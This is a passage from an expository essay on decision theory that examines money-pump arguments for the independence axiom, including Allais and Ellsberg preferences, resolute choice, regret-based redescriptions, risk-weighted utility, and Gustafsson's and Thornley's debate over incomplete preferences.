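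She might instead care about keeping to her plans. Then getting the safe million and keeping her plan could be better for her than getting the lottery and breaking it. Gustafsson thinks it is irrational to care about this for its own sake, because having once decided to do something is not in itself a reason to do it. His example is an agent like the job candidate, who plans to refuse every trade. At the last node, she prefers to make the final trade. She already preferred what she would get by that trade to what she would keep when she adopted the plan, so the plan never reflected her preference between the two.

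That part of his objection does not carry over to the Allais case. Before the draw, the agent in the lock-in tree compares waiting and then playing safe with waiting and then taking the lottery, and she prefers the first. Her plan therefore reflects a real preference about what to do at that node. She can say that she is respecting this preference and that adopting the plan has no weight of its own.

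In *To Have One's Cake and Eat It, Too* (1995), Wlodek Rabinowicz argued that foresight and resoluteness are compatible, because an agent can adjust her preferences to her plan and foresee that she will. *Money-Pump Arguments* takes from him a modest rule, under which an agent follows her plan unless she prefers to depart from it. The rule avoids the first half of the dilemma, since she never acts against a preference. It doesn't help in the lock-in tree if she strictly prefers the lottery at the later node, but it would help where the two options tie, as they did in Elga and Gustafsson's example before they added a small penalty to the bet she already held.

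The best reply to the dilemma is that we misdescribed her preference at the later node. We said that she "still prefers" the lottery because she values it at 1.65 and the safe million at 1. Those are the values she would give the two options if she were offered them without the earlier draw. An agent of Machina's kind has never preferred the lottery in this position, after missing an 89% chance of a million. She ranked the safe million higher before the draw and still does, so she neither acts against her preference nor changes it.

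This reply requires her to reject what *Money-Pump Arguments* calls Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that the rational status of an option at a node does not depend on parts of the tree that she can no longer reach. The book assumes this principle until its chapter on resolute choice, and backward induction relies on it. Someone who accepts separability will see her supposed stable preference as an unreasonable concern with things that didn't happen, while someone who doesn't accept it will think the dilemma assumes the point in dispute.

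There is some reason to accept separability here. Suppose the agent reaches the later node and has forgotten what the failed branch would have paid. She knows the two prizes and their exact odds, and knows that nothing else will happen. According to the table, she still cannot tell which option to take, because she should play safe if the failed branch would have paid a million and gamble if it would have paid nothing. A missing fact about the past often matters because it bears on what will happen next or on what one owes to somebody, but this one does neither. A defender of the Allais preferences can accept this result without contradicting herself, though most people attracted to gamble 1 probably did not expect their later choice to depend on remembering such a fact.

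### The debate over giving up consequentialism

*On The Independence Axiom*, a recent essay on the forum LessWrong, defends resolute choice by comparing independence with Euclid's parallel postulate. Mathematicians tried for centuries to derive that postulate from the others, until János Bolyai and Nikolai Lobachevsky found that geometry works without it. The essay's author thinks decision theory can likewise do without independence. The argument starts from Hammond's result that dynamic consistency and consequentialism together imply the axiom, so someone who rejects independence can keep dynamic consistency by giving up consequentialism.

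The essay uses "consequentialism" to mean choosing at each node based on what is still possible, which is close to Decision-Tree Separability. Hammond used the word for another axiom, which concerned different trees that make the same distributions available.

The essay at first presented sophisticated choice as another way to avoid money pumps. The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that, on the usual definition of a money pump, sophisticated choosers sometimes fall into one. The author accepted this in a note and now relies on resolute choice alone. Another commenter tried to make a sophisticated chooser pay repeatedly by adding small bonuses that each upset the last agreement. Someone replied that this works only if she keeps being wrong about which offers are coming, and that one could take money from any agent who kept making that mistake.

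Thornley also raised Gustafsson's dilemma. The author's answer has the same form as the reply above, but uses Ole Peters's ergodicity economics. In this theory, an agent judges a series of bets by the long-run growth rate of her wealth. She acts as though utility were the logarithm of money when each bet multiplies her wealth, and as though it were money itself when each bet adds to her wealth. The author claims that her preference for growth over the whole path stays constant, so that she neither acts against it nor revises it at any node.

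Several commenters doubted that this agent violates independence. One pointed out that an expected utility maximiser with logarithmic utility would make the same bets when wealth changes multiplicatively. When wealth changes additively, she would be almost risk-neutral about bets that are small compared with her wealth. The author answered that ergodicity economics prescribes exact risk neutrality in the additive case, so the two agents differ. The commenter replied that they differ noticeably only over large bets, where risk neutrality risks ruin and so is bad for growth.

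A more general criticism is that keeping to a plan does not distinguish the author's agent from her rivals, since expected utility maximisers keep to their plans too. To show that consequentialism is dispensable, the author needs a case where fresh evaluation at a node would favour a different option but sticking to the plan is still rational. It is not clear that the essay's growth-maximising agent provides one. Fresh evaluation would favour a different option for the risk-weighted agent in the lock-in tree, so Buchak's theory is a better test of the author's view than ergodicity economics.

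A commenter also recommended Buchak because she compares the possible futures of one person with the members of a population. Someone who cares about equality does not judge a society by simply adding up everyone's welfare, and a person may similarly judge a gamble by how well all her possible selves would do. The comparison helps explain why an agent would rank whole gambles before the draw, but it supports resoluteness less well. The worse-off members of a society still exist after we have compared societies, but once the 89% event has failed, no possible self remains who might enjoy that million.

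For further support, the essay cites updateless decision theory, which some AI alignment researchers developed. An updateless agent chooses a policy for all the observations she might make and does not reconsider it after making an observation. The essay quotes Scott Garrabrant, who thinks that all arguments for expected utility assume that after an observation you stop caring about the worlds in which it went differently. Machina rejected this assumption. But one commenter replied that an updateless agent can still satisfy independence when ranking policies, in which case giving up updating does not by itself justify the Allais preferences.

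Hill (2013), in *Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity*, argues that an agent can depart from expected utility and still satisfy both dynamic consistency and consequentialism. In his view, dynamic consistency should apply only to the contingencies that the agent herself envisages and plans for, not to those that a theorist selects. An agent who never considered that she might hear about tickets 12 to 100 has no plan to break. This restriction answers arguments based on many trees that only a theorist has considered, but probably not the one based on the lock-in tree, since a money-pump argument requires the agent to know in advance what choices she will face.

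The simplest case for consequentialism in the discussion came from a commenter who wrote that if you violate it, "you are leaving money on the table." You pick an option that satisfies your preferences less well than another available option. Being money-pumped is bad for the same reason, so it would be odd to insist on avoiding money pumps while giving up consequentialism.

The two losses differ more than that suggests. The sophisticated agent who locks in is poorer by the fee whichever ticket wins. The resolute agent who takes the safe million gives up a lottery that might have paid her nothing, so she is not worse off in every state. She can consistently avoid money pumps and reject consequentialism if the problem with money pumps is the sure loss. But if the problem is that the agent passes over something she prefers, as Gustafsson's Principle of Prospect Guidance implies, the same criticism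 applies to her, unless she can maintain that she did not prefer the lottery at that node, with the million already missed.

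## Redescribing the outcomes or the lotteries

A resolute agent with Allais preferences thinks a million she has already missed out on can bear on what she should choose next. Some defenders of the preferences include such facts in their descriptions of the outcomes. They think that winning nothing after turning down a certain million is worse than just winning nothing, and that the preferences therefore don't violate the independence axiom. Others don't redescribe the outcomes, but deny that a two-stage lottery is worth the same as a one-stage lottery with the same overall odds.

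### Winning nothing after passing up a million

Someone who takes gamble 2 and wins nothing knows that she could have had a million for certain. Someone who takes gamble 4 and wins nothing would probably have won nothing anyway, so she has less to regret. Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, trace this reply back to Raiffa, who described it in 1968 without endorsing it. It changes one cell of Allais's table:

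| | 1% | 10% | 89% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $1M | $1M | $1M |
| Gamble 2 | $0 with regret | $5M | $1M |
| Gamble 3 | $1M | $1M | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $5M | $0 |

Independence for Constant Prospects applies to the original table because gambles 2 and 4 have a part in common, a 10/11 chance of $5M and otherwise nothing. In the new table, losing in that part of gamble 2 also brings regret, which makes it worse than the same part of gamble 4. The two pairs of gambles now differ in more than the last column, so the axiom doesn't apply and the Allais preferences no longer violate it.

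Expected utility theory then permits the Allais preferences, but only if the regret is severe. With the same utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for nothing, $1M and $5M, and a utility of R for nothing with regret, Gamble 2 has an expected utility of 0.89 + 0.20 + 0.01R. This is below 1 only if R is below −9, so the regret would have to be more than nine times as bad as $1M is good. If the utility of $5M is only 1.3, R still has to be below −2.

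The redescription also blocks the argument from the coin-first tree. An agent who goes down at both nodes has a 0.5% chance of nothing with regret, since she takes gamble 2 on heads and ticket 1 may win. An agent who goes up at both nodes has no such chance. The outcomes of the two plans therefore no longer pair off, so the dominance premise doesn't apply. With R = −10, going up at both nodes is worth 0.60 (ignoring the dollar) and going down at both is worth 0.55, so she prefers going up before the toss as well as after it. Paying the dollar lets her avoid the 0.5% chance of the worst outcome.

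### When two outcomes count as different

Raiffa complained that, with this flexibility, zero is no longer the same as zero. The psychologist Amos Tversky objected in 1975 that if theorists may interpret outcomes however they like, they can make any choices fit the axioms, and the theory becomes empty both as a description and as advice. Money-pump arguments would also fail if there were no limits on how outcomes could be distinguished, because no sequence of choices could then count against anyone's rationality. *Money-Pump Arguments* considers, for example, an agent who refuses to pay for a job she started with because, for her, having it at a price when she could have kept it for free is a worse outcome than simply having it at that price.

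Some redescriptions are clearly right, however. In an example by the economist Amartya Sen, a guest takes the middle slice of cake when offered a large, a middle and a small one, but takes the small slice when offered only the middle and small ones. Her choices are inconsistent if only size matters, but they make sense once we know that she thinks it rude to take the largest slice.

The philosopher John Broome proposed that two outcomes count as distinct exactly when some difference between them makes it rational to prefer one to the other. *Money-Pump Arguments* uses a similar test, under which two outcomes are the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. On Broome's test, redescription can't turn the Allais preferences into a counterexample to independence. If it is rational to mind the regret, the outcomes differ and the preferences satisfy the axiom. If it isn't,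 the outcomes are the same, and someone whose only reason is regret has no good reason for her preferences. We can't use the coin-first tree to determine which is true, because we need to know which outcomes are the same before we can say that one plan dominates the other.

If the regret is a feeling, she can reasonably want to avoid it, because a miserable evening spent thinking about the lost million is a real part of someone's life. But then her preference for gamble 1 should weaken when nobody would have the feeling, for example if she chooses for a stranger who will hear only how much he has won. If she would still choose gamble 1 for him, her own regret doesn't explain her preference. If she instead minds the bare fact of having passed up a million, whether or not anyone feels bad about it, it is harder to see why that should matter.

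James Dreier objected to Broome's test because a reason that could justify a preference may not be the agent's own reason. Baccelli and Mongin share this worry and prefer to ask whether the agent has a preference between the two outcomes. But they doubt that questioning her would settle Allais's case, because a theorist constructed the redescribed table, and she may never have had it in mind.

### What theories of regret and disappointment imply

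Baccelli and Mongin also object that the table above is incomplete. If one of tickets 2 to 11 wins, someone who took gamble 1 has missed out on $5M, and she may regret that too. Whether the Allais preferences survive then depends on the balance of all the regrets. They add that the redescription saves the axiom only trivially, by stopping it from applying. A better defence would show that the axiom, together with the agent's first preference, leads to her second.

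To test the reply, they use economists' existing theories of regret and disappointment, and find that a theory can preserve the axiom or reproduce the Allais preferences, but not both. Regret preserves the axiom if it depends on what the agent won and what the other gamble would have paid on the same numbered ticket. If ticket 1 is drawn, gambles 2 and 4 both pay nothing, while gambles 1 and 3 would each have paid a million, so the regret is the same in both pairs. On tickets 12 to 100 there is no regret in either pair, because the two gambles pay the same. So an agent who cares about regret in this sense satisfies the sure-thing principle and can't have the Allais preferences. Disappointment instead depends on how what she won compares with what the same gamble might have paid, and she has higher hopes with gamble 2 than with gamble 4.

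Regret can produce a similar pattern if each option is settled by a separate draw. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, examine a related pair of choices in which most people prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. They let utility depend on both what the agent gets and what the other option would have given her, and add a penalty for regret that grows quickly with the size of the loss. This yields both preferences. The agent violates independence if we describe outcomes only by the money she receives, but satisfies it if we include the money she would have received. But under the second description the axiom no longer links the two choices, because the parts that the options shared under the first description now differ according to which option she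 took. Baccelli and Mongin criticise trivial rescues of this kind.

### Putting the attitude to risk into the outcomes

In 2015 the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposed a redescription that makes every follower of Buchak's theory an expected utility maximiser. He treats an outcome together with the gamble that produced it as a single, finer outcome. Its new utility is the old one multiplied by

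[r(chance of at least this outcome) − r(chance of a better one)] / probability of this outcome.

For $1M in gamble 2, with r(p) = p², the multiplier is (0.99² − 0.10²)/0.89 = 1.09. For $5M it is 0.10²/0.10 = 0.1. The expected value of the new utilities is 0.89 × 1.09 + 0.10 × 0.2 = 0.9901, the same as the gamble's risk-weighted value.

Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, accepts that the construction is consistent, which she had doubted anyone could achieve. Her objection is that the new utilities don't measure anything recognisable. Gamble 2 shows the problem. The zero point of a utility function is arbitrary, so subtracting 2 from every old utility should change nothing:

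| Outcome of gamble 2 | Old utility | New utility | Old utility minus 2 | New utility after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −3.98 |
| $1M | 1 | 1.09 | −1 | −1.09 |
| $5M | 2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

Both versions rank the four gambles the same way. But in the first, winning a million in gamble 2 is better than winning five million, and in the second it is worse. If there is a fact about which the agent would rather win, the new utilities do not reflect it. Buchak concludes that they conflate how much the agent values an outcome with how much weight she gives to a chance of it.

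The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz still prefers to keep the expected utility rule and look for suitable constraints on the utility function. He notes that Mongin and Baccelli (2020), in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, call this "utterly unpractical" for regret, and concedes that they may be right. If so, that is a reason to use another formula for some purposes, but it doesn't show that the preferences conflict with expected utility theory.

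### Money as a gamble

Describing outcomes more finely can also count against the Allais preferences. Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg pointed out that nobody values money for its own sake. A million dollars may buy a house next to a lifelong friend or a house with lead in the soil, so it is a gamble too. Expected utility theory gives the same answer whether we treat $1M as a final outcome or as a gamble with the same expected utility. Risk-weighted expected utility theory does not, because gamble 1 is no longer free of risk.

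Buchak (2017), in *Replies to Commentators*, reports their calculations. They replaced each sum with a bell curve of possible utilities, centred on 0 for nothing, 1 for $1M and 2 for $5M. If the curves have a spread of 0.2 or more, no function of the form r(p) = pˣ yields the Allais preferences. At a spread of 0.1, exponents from 2.05 to 2.9 do, but a spread that small requires the agent to be almost certain that her life will go better with the million than without it.

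Buchak answers that the curves should not be symmetrical. Having $1M makes disasters much less likely but doesn't rule them out, so its curve should have a long tail on the bad side, and the curve for no money should have a long tail on the good side. With such tails, and a utility for $5M of only 1.3, she recovers the preferences with r(p) = p² and a spread of up to 0.17. She concedes that all these numbers are speculative.

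Her other answer is that people take the thought experiment at face value and treat the sums as final outcomes. If they are wrong to do so, their reasoning about certainty doesn't apply to real money, but it would still be good reasoning about the idealised case. This answer defends the theory but somewhat weakens the example, because someone facing a real offer of a million dollars might then have no reason to prefer gamble 1.

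### Valuing chances

Richard Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, suggest that people care about the objective chances of getting a good, and not just about getting it. They think that chances often have diminishing marginal value, so that a half chance of a prize is worth more than half of the prize. This explains Ellsberg's pattern. Suppose the agent thinks it equally likely that the urn contains no black balls or no yellow ones, and values a chance c of winning at √c:

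| | Chance if no black | Chance if no yellow | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.577 |
| Bet 2 | 0 | 2/3 | 0.408 |
| Bet 3 | 1 | 1/3 | 0.789 |
| Bet 4 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.816 |

She prefers bet 1 to bet 2 and bet 4 to bet 3 while maximising an expected value. The states are now the possible urns and the outcomes are chances of winning, so the bets no longer share a yellow column. Baccelli and Mongin find the redescription of Ellsberg's case the most satisfactory of those they examine, partly because it changes the states as well as the outcomes.

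This agent is still vulnerable in the coin-first tree. Before the toss, she has exactly a half chance of winning whether she plans to go up at both nodes or down at both, and going up costs a dollar, so she prefers to go down. After the toss, she prefers to go up. Counting chances as outcomes doesn't help her, because the chances change when the coin lands. To avoid the problem, she has to value the plan differently when she will learn the result of the toss before choosing.

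### Valuing a lottery one stage at a time

The economist Uzi Segal modeled such agents in 1990. They replace each later lottery with a sure outcome they value equally, then value the first stage. So they need not accept the principle about two-stage lotteries that Mongin pointed out.

An agent who uses risk-weighted expected utility in this way escapes the argument from the coin-first tree. If she goes up at both nodes, she expects something worth 1 on heads and 0.02 on tails. Since r(½) = ¼, this plan is worth 0.02 + ¼ × 0.98 = 0.265 (again ignoring the dollar). Going down at both nodes gives her 0.9901 or 0.0121, so that plan is worth 0.257. She therefore denies that going down is better, even though it gives her the same odds and costs a dollar less.

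She escapes the lock-in tree as well. Waiting gives her an 89% chance of something worth 1 and an 11% chance of a lottery worth 1.65, so it is worth 1 + 0.11² × 0.65 = 1.008. Locking in is worth only 0.995, so she waits and pays nothing.

But now she values gamble 2 at 0.9901 if she hears the result all at once, and at 1.008 if someone first announces whether tickets 12 to 100 have lost. She would pay for the announcement even if she had no choice left to make, and would end up poorer by the fee whichever ticket won. She might say that she cares about how the news arrives. But then the final outcomes should include it, since they are meant to capture everything she cares about, and Broome's test applies again. If she doesn't care how the news arrives, she is paying for something she doesn't value.

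### Ellsberg's bets in the coin-first tree

Put Ellsberg's bets into the coin-first tree. On heads, the agent chooses between bet 1 less $1 and bet 2. On tails, she chooses between bet 4 less $1 and bet 3. Here is when each plan wins:

| Ball | Up at both nodes (bets 1 and 4) | Down at both nodes (bets 2 and 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Red | on heads | on tails |
| Black | on tails | on heads |
| Yellow | on tails | on tails |

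Whichever ball is drawn, each plan wins on exactly one side of the coin, so each has a half chance of winning whatever the urn contains. Going up at both nodes gives the same prospect as going down at both, less $1. A maxmin agent who evaluates whole plans therefore values going up at 49 and going down at 50. But after the toss she goes up whichever side the coin lands on, so she follows the worse plan.

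An agent who applies maxmin to each branch separately values bets 1 and 4 at 33.3 and 66.7, which average 50, or 49 after subtracting the dollar. She values bets 2 and 3 at 0 and 33.3, which average 16.7. She prefers going up both before and after the toss, and denies that the other plan dominates it.

Valuing the plan at 16.7 is hard to defend. It means assuming that the urn has no black balls if the coin lands heads and no yellow balls if it lands tails, but the coin doesn't change what is in the urn. Every probability function in her set gives the plan an expected value of 50. If she used the 16.7 figure when committing before the toss, she would apparently give up a known half chance of $100 for a certain $20.

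Her best answer is that she will not face a known half chance when she chooses. Theorists distinguish between randomising before and after the uncertainty about the urn is resolved. If the coin is tossed after the ball is drawn, she has an even chance of winning whatever the ball's colour, but if it is tossed first, she then holds an ambiguous bet. Raiffa treats the two orders as equivalent when he advises tossing a coin.

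The physical order cannot matter much by itself, since someone could draw the ball first and keep it hidden until after the toss, and the agent would know no more about it than before. The difference is in what she knows when she chooses. Bradley and Stefánsson accept that an agent who wants known chances will prefer to bet before she learns how the coin landed, and will avoid learning it too early. They think that citing this behavior as evidence of irrationality begs the question, since we would expect it from someone who values known chances.

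### Which assumption to give up

Bradley and Stefánsson use this idea to defend the Ellsberg preferences in decision trees generally. They reject Reduction, their name for the requirement that preferences between plans match preferences between one-shot options that pay the same in every state. Once someone learns that the ball drawn from Ellsberg's urn is not yellow, bet 4 no longer has a known chance of winning. Someone who knows that this news may come is in a different position from someone who bets once and waits for the draw, so Bradley and Stefánsson see no reason why her preferences between plans should match her preferences between one-shot bets.

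Bradley and Stefánsson treat fairness differently. Suppose someone can give an indivisible good to one person, or pay a small cost to toss a coin between two others. Once the coin has landed, giving the good to the first person would save the cost. But the toss gave the other two a chance, which itself benefited them, and ignoring the result would take that benefit away. So the past toss gives the chooser a reason to keep to the plan. The same reasoning explains why Machina's mother should not toss again. If she tossed again whenever Abigail won the first toss, Benjamin's overall chance would be three quarters. Bradley and Stefánsson find no such lasting benefit in the Ellsberg case, so they don't recommend resolute choice there.

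Rejecting Reduction is harder to defend in Elga and Gustafsson's three-node tree than in the coin-first tree. After either piece of news, the heads bet less $1 will be worth 29 to the agent. If she values the free plan of keeping that bet by what it will be worth then, the plan is worth 29, while paying to avoid the news leaves her with the heads bet less $2, which is worth 48. She therefore no longer ranks the free plan above paying, and can't be accused of following a plan that is worse by her own ranking. But the free plan gives her a dollar more in every state, so she has to deny that more money in every state is better, unless hearing the news is part of the outcome. In the coin-first tree, she only had to deny a principle about odds.

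For the Allais preferences, Bradley and Stefánsson also recommend giving up Reduction. They argue that someone who wants to avoid risk or regret should take the certain million once tickets 12 to 100 are ruled out, whatever those tickets would have paid, even though she prefers gamble 4 to gamble 3 in a single choice. This fits a person who gives special importance to certainty, but not the follower of Buchak with r(p) = p². She prefers gamble 4 to gamble 3 only if her utility for $5M is above 1.21, and in that case she also prefers the lottery to the certain million at the later node. If she gives up Reduction, she should plan to take the lottery there, whatever tickets 12 to 100 would have paid.

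## Which versions of the independence axiom the arguments support

If the argument from the coin-first tree succeeds, the Allais and Ellsberg preferences are irrational and no longer count as counterexamples to independence. But the tree supports a different version of the axiom from the one that expected utility theory requires, so the argument doesn't establish the theory. Gustafsson argues separately for the other versions, and he has to assume more for those that the theory requires.

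### Four versions and what each forbids

Let A, B, C and D be any prospects, and let ApC again be a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. The versions are:

- Weak version: if she prefers A to B, she must not prefer BpC to ApC.
- Strong version: if she prefers A to B, she must prefer ApC to BpC.
- Biconditional version: she ranks A at least as high as B if and only if she ranks ApC at least as high as BpC.
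- Independence for Constant Prospects: if she prefers ApC to BpC, she must not prefer BpD to ApD.

The strong version is the one in the usual list of four axioms. The biconditional version implies the other three. The following table shows what the first three versions forbid:

| Her view of A and B | Her view of ApC and BpC | Versions that forbid this |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers A | Prefers BpC | Weak, strong, biconditional |
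| Prefers A | Indifferent, or cannot rank them | Strong, biconditional |
| Indifferent | Prefers one, or cannot rank them | Biconditional |
| Cannot rank them | Prefers one, or indifferent | Biconditional |

Independence for Constant Prospects is not in the table because it applies only to comparisons between mixtures, not to the comparison between A and B on their own.

For this reason, the Allais preferences alone, which include no preference between A (a certain million) and B (a 10/11 chance of five million), violate neither the weak nor the strong version. An agent who also prefers one of these prospects to the other violates both versions. Someone who prefers B violates them by preferring gamble 1 to gamble 2, and someone who prefers A violates them by preferring gamble 4 to gamble 3.

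The risk-weighted agent with r(p) = p² prefers B, but a follower of Buchak's theory can have the Allais preferences and be indifferent between A and B. This happens when r(p) = (e²ᵖ − 1)/(e² − 1) and the utility of $5M is about 1.238. A and B are then both worth 1. Gamble 1 is worth 1 and gamble 2 about 0.985, while gamble 3 is worth about 0.0385 and gamble 4 about 0.0429. These values give her the Allais preferences, but an argument for the weak or strong version alone would not count against them.

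The same is true of Ellsberg's urn. The maxmin agent violates the weak version because she prefers a bet on red to a bet on black after learning that the ball is not yellow. The Ellsberg preferences do not include this preference.

### The weak version needs only two premises

To defend the weak version, Gustafsson uses Case 2, the one-choice tree in which chance moves first. Its general form is:

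```
      p
draw -------> [1] -- up ----> A
 |             |
 |             +---- down --> B
 |   1 - p
 +----------> C
```

The risk-weighted agent preferred the lottery to the safe million when each was offered alone, but preferred the safe million when each was part of a mixture. In this tree, she had to violate the Principle of Prospect Guidance either before or after the draw. The same is true of anyone who prefers A to B but BpC to ApC. Before the draw, the principle forbids planning to go up, because that plan's prospect is ApC. At node 1, it forbids going down. By the Principle of Preferential Invulnerability, such preferences are irrational.

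The argument doesn't require a dominance principle, because it compares only prospects that she has already ranked. It doesn't require soured prospects either, because nobody charges her a fee.

There are few premises for a critic to reject. She can reject Prospect Guidance, as a resolute chooser does, or deny that a conflict in a merely possible decision tree makes anyone's preferences irrational.

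### Why the weak version is not enough

The weak version of the independence axiom forbids only reversals of preference, so it allows an agent's preference between two options to disappear when she mixes both with something else. To show that this matters, Gustafsson invents Cancelling Utility Theory, which satisfies completeness, transitivity, continuity and the weak version but is not expected utility theory. He doesn't claim that the theory is plausible.

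In this theory every final outcome is good, neutral or cancelling. A cancelling outcome is not bad, but a chance of one offsets an equal chance of a good outcome. If G(X) is the probability that X gives a good outcome and C(X) the probability that it gives a cancelling one, the value of X is

V(X) = G(X) − C(X), or 0 if that is negative.

Here is what happens when we mix a good outcome and a neutral one with the same cancelling outcome:

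| Prospect | Chance of good | Chance of cancelling | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good for certain | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| Neutral for certain | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 80% good, 20% cancelling | 80% | 20% | 0.6 |
| 80% neutral, 20% cancelling | 0% | 20% | 0 |
| 50% good, 50% cancelling | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 50% neutral, 50% cancelling | 0% | 50% | 0 |

The agent prefers good to neutral, and still does when each has an 80% chance. When each has a 50% chance, she is indifferent, which violates the strong version. No utility function could produce this, because the expected utilities would still differ by half the difference between good and neutral.

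But she never reverses a preference. Mixing two prospects with the same third prospect shrinks the difference between their values of G − C without changing its sign. The floor at 0 can then hide the difference but can't reverse it. The theory also satisfies Independence for Constant Prospects, for the same reason. So even if the coin-first tree and Case 2 both succeed, they don't rule out every alternative to expected utility theory.

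### What the stronger versions need

To exclude such theories, Gustafsson strengthens the dominance premise. The weak principle used in the coin-first tree applies only when every outcome of one prospect is better than the corresponding outcome of the other. The Strong Principle of Equiprobable Dominance requires a preference even if only one outcome is better, as long as none is worse. Cancelling Utility Theory violates it because the theory does not rank an even chance of good or cancelling above an even chance of neutral or cancelling, although the two differ only in that the first has good in place of neutral. Buchak should accept the strong principle, since her principle of stochastic dominance implies it.

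The next step in the argument is to turn a case where a preference disappears into one where it reverses. Suppose an agent prefers a million for certain to a 10/11 chance of five million, but is indifferent between gamble 3, which amounts to an 11% chance of getting the first option, and gamble 4, which amounts to an 11% chance of getting the second.

1. She prefers the certain million by some margin, so she would also prefer, say, $999,999 to the 10/11 chance of five million.
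2. By strong dominance, she prefers gamble 3 to an 11% chance of $999,999.
3. She is indifferent between gambles 3 and 4, so by transitivity she prefers gamble 4 to an 11% chance of $999,999.

She now prefers $999,999 to the 10/11 chance of $5 million, but prefers an 11% chance of that gamble to an 11% chance of $999,999. This violates the weak version, so Case 2 applies.

A similar derivation works for the biconditional version when she is indifferent between A and B but prefers ApC to BpC. She prefers B to A⁻, a slightly worse version of A, but if the difference between A and A⁻ is small enough, she still prefers A⁻pC to BpC, which is again a reversal.

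These derivations don't cover an agent who cannot rank some pair of prospects at all. Gustafsson excludes her by assuming completeness. His four arguments therefore compare as follows:

| | Weak | Constant Prospects | Strong | Biconditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prospect Guidance | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Preferential Invulnerability | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Continuity of Strict Preference | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
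| Equiprobable dominance | None | Weak | Strong | Strong |
| Transitivity | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Completeness | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does this version alone forbid the Allais and Ellsberg preferences? | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Does it yield expected utility theory with the other three axioms? | No | No | Yes | Yes |

A defender of expected utility theory already accepts transitivity and completeness as axioms, so she makes no further assumptions by using them here. But anyone who doubts completeness can reject both that axiom and this argument for independence, which relies on it.

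### Preferences with gaps

An agent's preferences are incomplete if, for some pair of options, she neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them. Philosophers call this a preferential gap. We can't tell a gap from indifference by observing a single choice, since the agent might take either option in both cases.

The usual way to tell indifference from a preferential gap is to make one option slightly better or worse. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Elliott Thornley compares a choice between two pots of ten dollar bills with a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone indifferent between the pots will prefer whichever one gets an extra dollar. Someone torn between the egg and the album may stay torn when a dollar is added to the egg, in which case she has a preferential gap.

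According to *Money-Pump Arguments*, this insensitivity gives completeness its practical content. If we replaced each of an expected utility maximiser's indifferences with a gap that she handled in exactly the same way, she would be no easier to exploit.

The argument in Case 2 also doesn't rule out gaps in an agent's preferences. Suppose she prefers A to B but cannot rank ApC and BpC. She can plan to go up, and then go up at node 1, without passing over a plan she prefers at either point. She therefore violates the strong version of independence without violating Prospect Guidance.

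### Gustafsson's change of mind about completeness

In a note to his 2020 paper, Gustafsson conceded that sequential dominance arguments seem unable to show that completeness is a rational requirement, citing his 2016 article *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*. By 2022, in *Money-Pump Arguments*, he thought he had found a money pump that worked against incomplete preferences.

The obvious attempt fails because the agent's preferences allow her to lose money but don't require it. If she owns the egg, she can swap it for the album, and then swap the album for the egg minus $1. At neither point does she prefer what she holds to what she is offered, so she might make both swaps and lose a dollar. But she might also stop at the album, and then she has lost nothing by her own standards.

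In 2016 Gustafsson thought the first swap was irrational if the agent went on to make the second, and permissible if she stopped. In the book he rejects this, because whether a choice is rational now should not depend on what in fact happens later. Since the first swap is irrational if the second follows, he concludes that it is irrational in any case. He therefore adopts a rule of precaution, that an agent should not move from an option to a later choice that might leave her with a soured version of it, if the later choice offers nothing she prefers to that soured version.

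The rule protects her from the two swaps, but Gustafsson then uses it to exploit her in a longer tree. With the egg and the album, it looks like this:

```
[1] -- pay ------> egg less $1
 |
 +---- decline --> [2] -- pay ------> egg less $2
                    |
                    +---- decline --> [3] -- swap -----> album

|

+---- decline --> [4] -- swap --> album less $1

|

+---- keep --> egg
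```

At node 4 she might choose either option. At node 3, declining could therefore leave her with the album less $1, and couldn't get her anything she prefers to the album, so under precaution she takes the album. At node 2, her choice is in effect between the egg less $2 and the album. She can't rank these, so she might choose either. At node 1, declining could therefore leave her with the egg less $2, and couldn't get her anything she prefers to the egg less $1. So she pays the dollar, although she would have kept the egg for free by declining every offer.

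This time the precautionary rule forces the agent to take the loss. But the rule seems too strict for an agent who is certain how she will choose later. If she knows that she would never take the egg less $2 at node 2, she has nothing to guard against at node 1. Gustafsson replies that he assumes nothing about her beliefs in arguing for the rule. Her certainty would matter if it were irrational for her to depart from her way of breaking ties. He thinks it isn't irrational, because he accepts Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that what is rational now does not depend on options she can no longer reach.

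### A policy that avoids the loss

Thornley proposes such a tie-breaking rule, under which the agent never chooses an option if she has already turned down something she prefers to it. An agent who swaps the egg for the album will then refuse the egg less $1, because she has turned down the egg, which she prefers.

The policy also works in the longer tree. If she declines to pay at node 1, she has turned down the egg less $1, so she will not take the egg less $2 at node 2. If she declines the album at node 3, she will not take the album less $1 at node 4. She therefore ends up with the album or the egg, and can decline the first offer without fear of losing money.

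Thornley argues that the policy never makes the agent act against a preference if her strict preferences are transitive, she knows what offers are coming, and she predicts her own choices. The policy would make her do so only if everything she could still get were worse than something she had turned down, and she would have foreseen that situation and avoided it.

This is a better defence than the resolute agent has in the lock-in tree. When that agent takes the safe million at node 2, she turns down a lottery she would prefer if she considered only what was still possible. The agent with a gap has no such preference to set aside. She still lets a past option influence her choice, so she violates separability, and Gustafsson would call the lost option a sunk cost. But she has to choose somehow between options she cannot rank, and if she may use a coin, it is hard to see why she may not use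 her memory of what she turned down. Preferential Invulnerability rules out only preferences that force a violation, and her gaps do not force one if Thornley's policy is permissible.

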